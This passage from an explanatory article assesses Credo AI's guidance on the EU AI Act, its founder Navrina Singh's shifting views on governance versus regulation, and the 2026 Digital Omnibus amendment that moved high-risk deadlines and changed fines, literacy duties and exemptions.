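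The company also signed the AI Pact, a European Commission scheme that encourages companies to prepare before the Act's duties apply. The Commission lists Credo AI among more than 230 signatories, which pledge to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to be high-risk and promote AI literacy among staff. These pledges closely resemble the first steps of Credo AI's method, which suggests that the Commission also considers those steps sensible preparation. But the pledges are not legally binding, and a company can carry them out without specialised software.

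In November 2025 Credo AI joined the working groups for another code, on labelling AI-generated content under Article 50. One group covered how providers should mark such content so that machines can detect it, and the other covered how deployers should disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts. Rovilos wrote that Credo AI would push for requirements that auditors could test, labels that worked across platforms, privacy protection, and methods that small firms could afford.

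The European Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026 (*Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The process succeeded, but that does not show how much of the code came from Credo AI.

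Rovilos had predicted that the code would arrive "well ahead" of the duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It arrived less than eight weeks before them, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. In November 2025 he advised companies to start designing for transparency at once. This was sound advice for companies that generate a lot of content, because a reliable watermark takes time to build and test.

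### How the early 2025 guidance held up

Credo AI's guidance from about January 2025 was less accurate about dates. Credo AI wrote that the code for general-purpose models should be ready by 2 May 2025. The code came ten weeks later, leaving model providers just over three weeks before their duties applied on 2 August. But Credo AI had warned that drafters might not finish the code, in which case the Commission could set common rules instead.

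In its guidance, Credo AI also expected harmonised standards in late 2025. They were still missing the following spring, when Lewis Silkin cited their absence as one reason the original high-risk deadline was unrealistic. A company that had planned to start technical testing when the standards arrived would have had to revise its schedule. The delay did not affect Credo AI's advice on the register, the questionnaire and the assignment of responsibilities, because none of these depended on the standards.

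Credo AI made a more serious mistake about the law itself when it wrote that live facial recognition by police in public spaces was "strictly forbidden". The Act does prohibit it in general, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member states may choose to allow. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reported that these concern very serious crimes, searches for victims and the prevention of serious threats such as terrorist attacks. The omission makes no difference to an employer screening CVs, but a company that supplies police forces could wrongly conclude from the guidance that no European force may ever use such a system.

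## 2025–2026: The case for preparing after the deadlines moved

In September 2025 Singh told an audience in Washington that the United States would lose the AI race with China unless the industry adopted tougher safety standards. Many AI leaders and the Trump administration argued instead that American companies needed loose guardrails to keep up. According to Axios, Singh thought America could not compete if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. She called President Trump's AI action plan a good start, but wanted the industry to invest more in assessing risk.

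### Had Singh changed her mind about regulation?

Singh distinguished governance, which a company chooses, from regulation, which the state imposes, so her call for tougher standards was not necessarily a call for more law. In her undated interview with NTT, her examples of governance included reducing unfairness and false output.

Governance and regulation can lead to the same practice. A retailer governs its AI when it decides that a recruiter must read every CV before the software rejects anyone. If a law required that review, the retailer could no longer drop it when it became expensive.

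That difference matters because the company doesn't bear all of the risk. A retailer loses little when its software wrongly rejects one good applicant, but the applicant may miss out on a job. A company that considers only its own risk tolerance may accept too much risk on other people's behalf. Singh's distinction is clear enough, but it doesn't show that voluntary governance can replace regulation.

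In her 2023 Senate statement, Singh had asked for compulsory disclosure and a federal regulator. The Axios report does not mention either request or suggest that she had withdrawn them. In a 2025 podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, she still called the role of governments "critical". But she spoke mostly about partnership between companies and policymakers, and wanted companies to adopt governance from the start, "not when something goes wrong and there is regulatory scrutiny".

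These views are compatible, since a regulator could require companies to disclose how they govern their AI. Her emphasis had moved from what Congress should require to what companies should do voluntarily. She kept that emphasis at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), she argued there that the challenge had shifted from building AI to verifying and governing it. Mozilla Ventures invests in Credo AI.

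### How the EU moved its deadlines

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The proposal mainly aimed to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to take effect in less than nine months. A Commission official said that "simplification is not deregulation", quoted in Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025).

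In the preamble to the final regulation, EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the policy analyst Laura Caroli considered the second problem more serious, because companies can show compliance without standards but the law cannot work without enforcers. Many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that the outside bodies that assess AI systems could not be officially appointed until those authorities existed.

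This could have left the provider of a remote biometric identification system unable to get its product assessed. In August 2026, the provider would have had no harmonised standards for assessing its own product, and it might have struggled to find the outside assessor it needed instead.

The negotiations nearly failed over AI in regulated products. Parliament wanted to exempt all of these products from the Act's direct requirements, arguing that other safety laws already covered them, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for the change. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that talks broke down about a week before negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The deal removed only machinery, one of twelve sectors, from the Act's main framework.

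Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The European Union published the regulation on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
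|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
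| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox running | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS explained in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra four months for marking content did not apply to chatbot notices or the labelling of deepfakes. A bank that stopped work on its chatbot notice because it had heard that the AI Act was postponed could have been in breach from 2 August. Model providers got no extra time either, and the Commission could fine them from the same day.

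### Did any core obligation change?

Credo AI responded with a playbook for companies. *The EU AI Omnibus, explained* (2026) called the amendment "not a rollback" and claimed that "not a single core obligation changed". This is the company's position, as no remark by Singh herself on the Omnibus is on record.

The first claim is fair because the Act remains in force, most transparency duties began on time, and the EU added two prohibitions. The second claim depends on what counts as "core".

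The AI literacy duty is now weaker. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. If a retailer trained its recruiters and half of them still misunderstood the software's scores, an authority could have argued that the training fell short of what the law required. With the new wording, the retailer can answer that suitable training is enough. The duty applies to every provider and deployer, so the change affects far more companies than most of the high-risk rules do.

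The simplified documentation form for smaller companies changes less, because it must still cover the same subjects. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), "small mid-caps" can also use the form. These are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized that have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify parts of their quality management, which only microenterprises could do before.

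The change in fines is larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million used to face a maximum fine of €15 million for neglecting its duties for high-risk AI systems. The maximum is now €4.5 million, because the cap is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. The reduction does not cover prohibited practices, for which the company still risks a fine of up to €35 million.

The registration requirement changed only slightly. A provider that exempts its Annex III system from the high-risk rules must still register it, but no longer has to submit a short summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still request the full assessment, so the change mainly affects journalists, researchers and others who would have read the summary in the database.

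Supervision became stricter for some large technology companies. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. National authorities would still supervise an unrelated retailer using the tool, and the retailer's duties would not change.

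Machinery is the clearest exception to Credo AI's claim. The Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, it must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law offers equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching duties in the AI Act. Orrick gives that deadline as 2028, but the date in the regulation is 2027.

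Credo AI's claim that the core obligations have not changed is essentially right for a company that sells or uses a CV-screening tool, because the risk management, data, oversight and monitoring duties all remain. Caroli likewise found the core requirements "substantively unchanged". But the claim is too broad for a machinery manufacturer. It also fails for AI literacy, the one duty that applies to almost every company, unless that duty is not counted as a core obligation.

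### The dispute over the delay

The best argument for the delay is the burden on small providers. Without harmonised standards, a start-up has to choose its own tests and then defend them to an authority. A multinational can pay lawyers and engineers to do that, but a company with 15 employees may have to take engineers off its product. EU lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date risked an unjustified rise in costs.

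The critics were more concerned about the people whom AI systems assess. Until December 2027, the Act does not require employers to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to judge them, or to have a competent person oversee it. Privacy and discrimination law still protects applicants, but they may find it hard to challenge a system they don't know about. The public database of high-risk systems will also not be available until mid-to-late 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026).

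Some systems could escape the high-risk rules altogether. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned of this before the final agreement, and the adopted text allows it. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells its first CV-screening tool in November 2027 can go on selling that model in 2030 without meeting the duties. The exemption is temporary for systems that public authorities are meant to use, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

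The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives vendors sixteen more months to qualify for it. The exemption will help vendors less if they often redesign their products, but it still gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

Other critics thought that postponing the deadlines would not fix the Act's problems. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, said that "a delay is not a solution". Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the problems lie in the Act's design. Standards meant to work across healthcare, policing and education may suit none of them well, and too few assessors are qualified under several laws at once. In her view, a provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it at the end of 2027.

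Raposo is right that a later date does not make a vague requirement clearer. But she understates the rest of the amendment when she calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". The EU also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product safety law together, and it let assessors apply once for approval under several laws. These measures address two of her complaints, although they will help only if the standards and assessors are ready in time.

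The timetable leaves little room for that. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, just three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. Credo AI also reminds companies that the adopted law does not include the "conditional delay" they may have read about. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished.

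### What is worth doing before the standards arrive?

Credo AI says companies should use the delay to prepare. The playbook offers a calendar running to December 2030 and a checklist of actions, with an owner for each. The company writes that most enterprises are missing obligations that already applied in 2026, but the page introducing the playbook gives no figures to support this.

The advice, like the company's 2025 guidance, is easiest to defend for work that does not depend on the standards, such as the register of AI systems. Companies already need to do some of this work, because they cannot give the required chatbot notices without knowing where their chatbots are.

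Deciding when to start detailed testing and documentation is harder. Suppose a start-up would spend €200,000 preparing its hiring tool now, with an even chance of having to redo a quarter of the work once the standards are final. The expected waste is half of €50,000, or €25,000. If waiting would mean a rush in late 2027 that added €40,000, the start-up should begin now. But if it might have to redo half the work, the expected waste rises to €50,000 and waiting becomes cheaper. The start-up could reduce the risk by first running tests it would want anyway, such as checking whether the tool rejects qualified older applicants, and leaving the formal paperwork until later.

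Experience so far gives some support for waiting. A provider that completed its high-risk paperwork for August 2026 spent the money sixteen months before the law required it, and may have to revise the paperwork when the standards appear. It could still have gained a safer product, or an advantage with customers who ask for evidence. Those benefits don't depend on a deadline, and Credo AI increasingly appeals to them. *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, Credo AI's invitation to its October event in New York, presents governance as the only way to trust AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and does not mention the AI Act.

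A company that buys AI has another reason not to rely on the deadline. If its vendor's CV-screening tool qualifies for the exemption, the high-risk duties may never apply to that tool, even after December 2027. The buyer can ask the vendor when it first put that model on the EU market and whether it plans to meet the high-risk requirements anyway. A buyer that wants bias tests, usable instructions and warnings about faults should write them into the contract.
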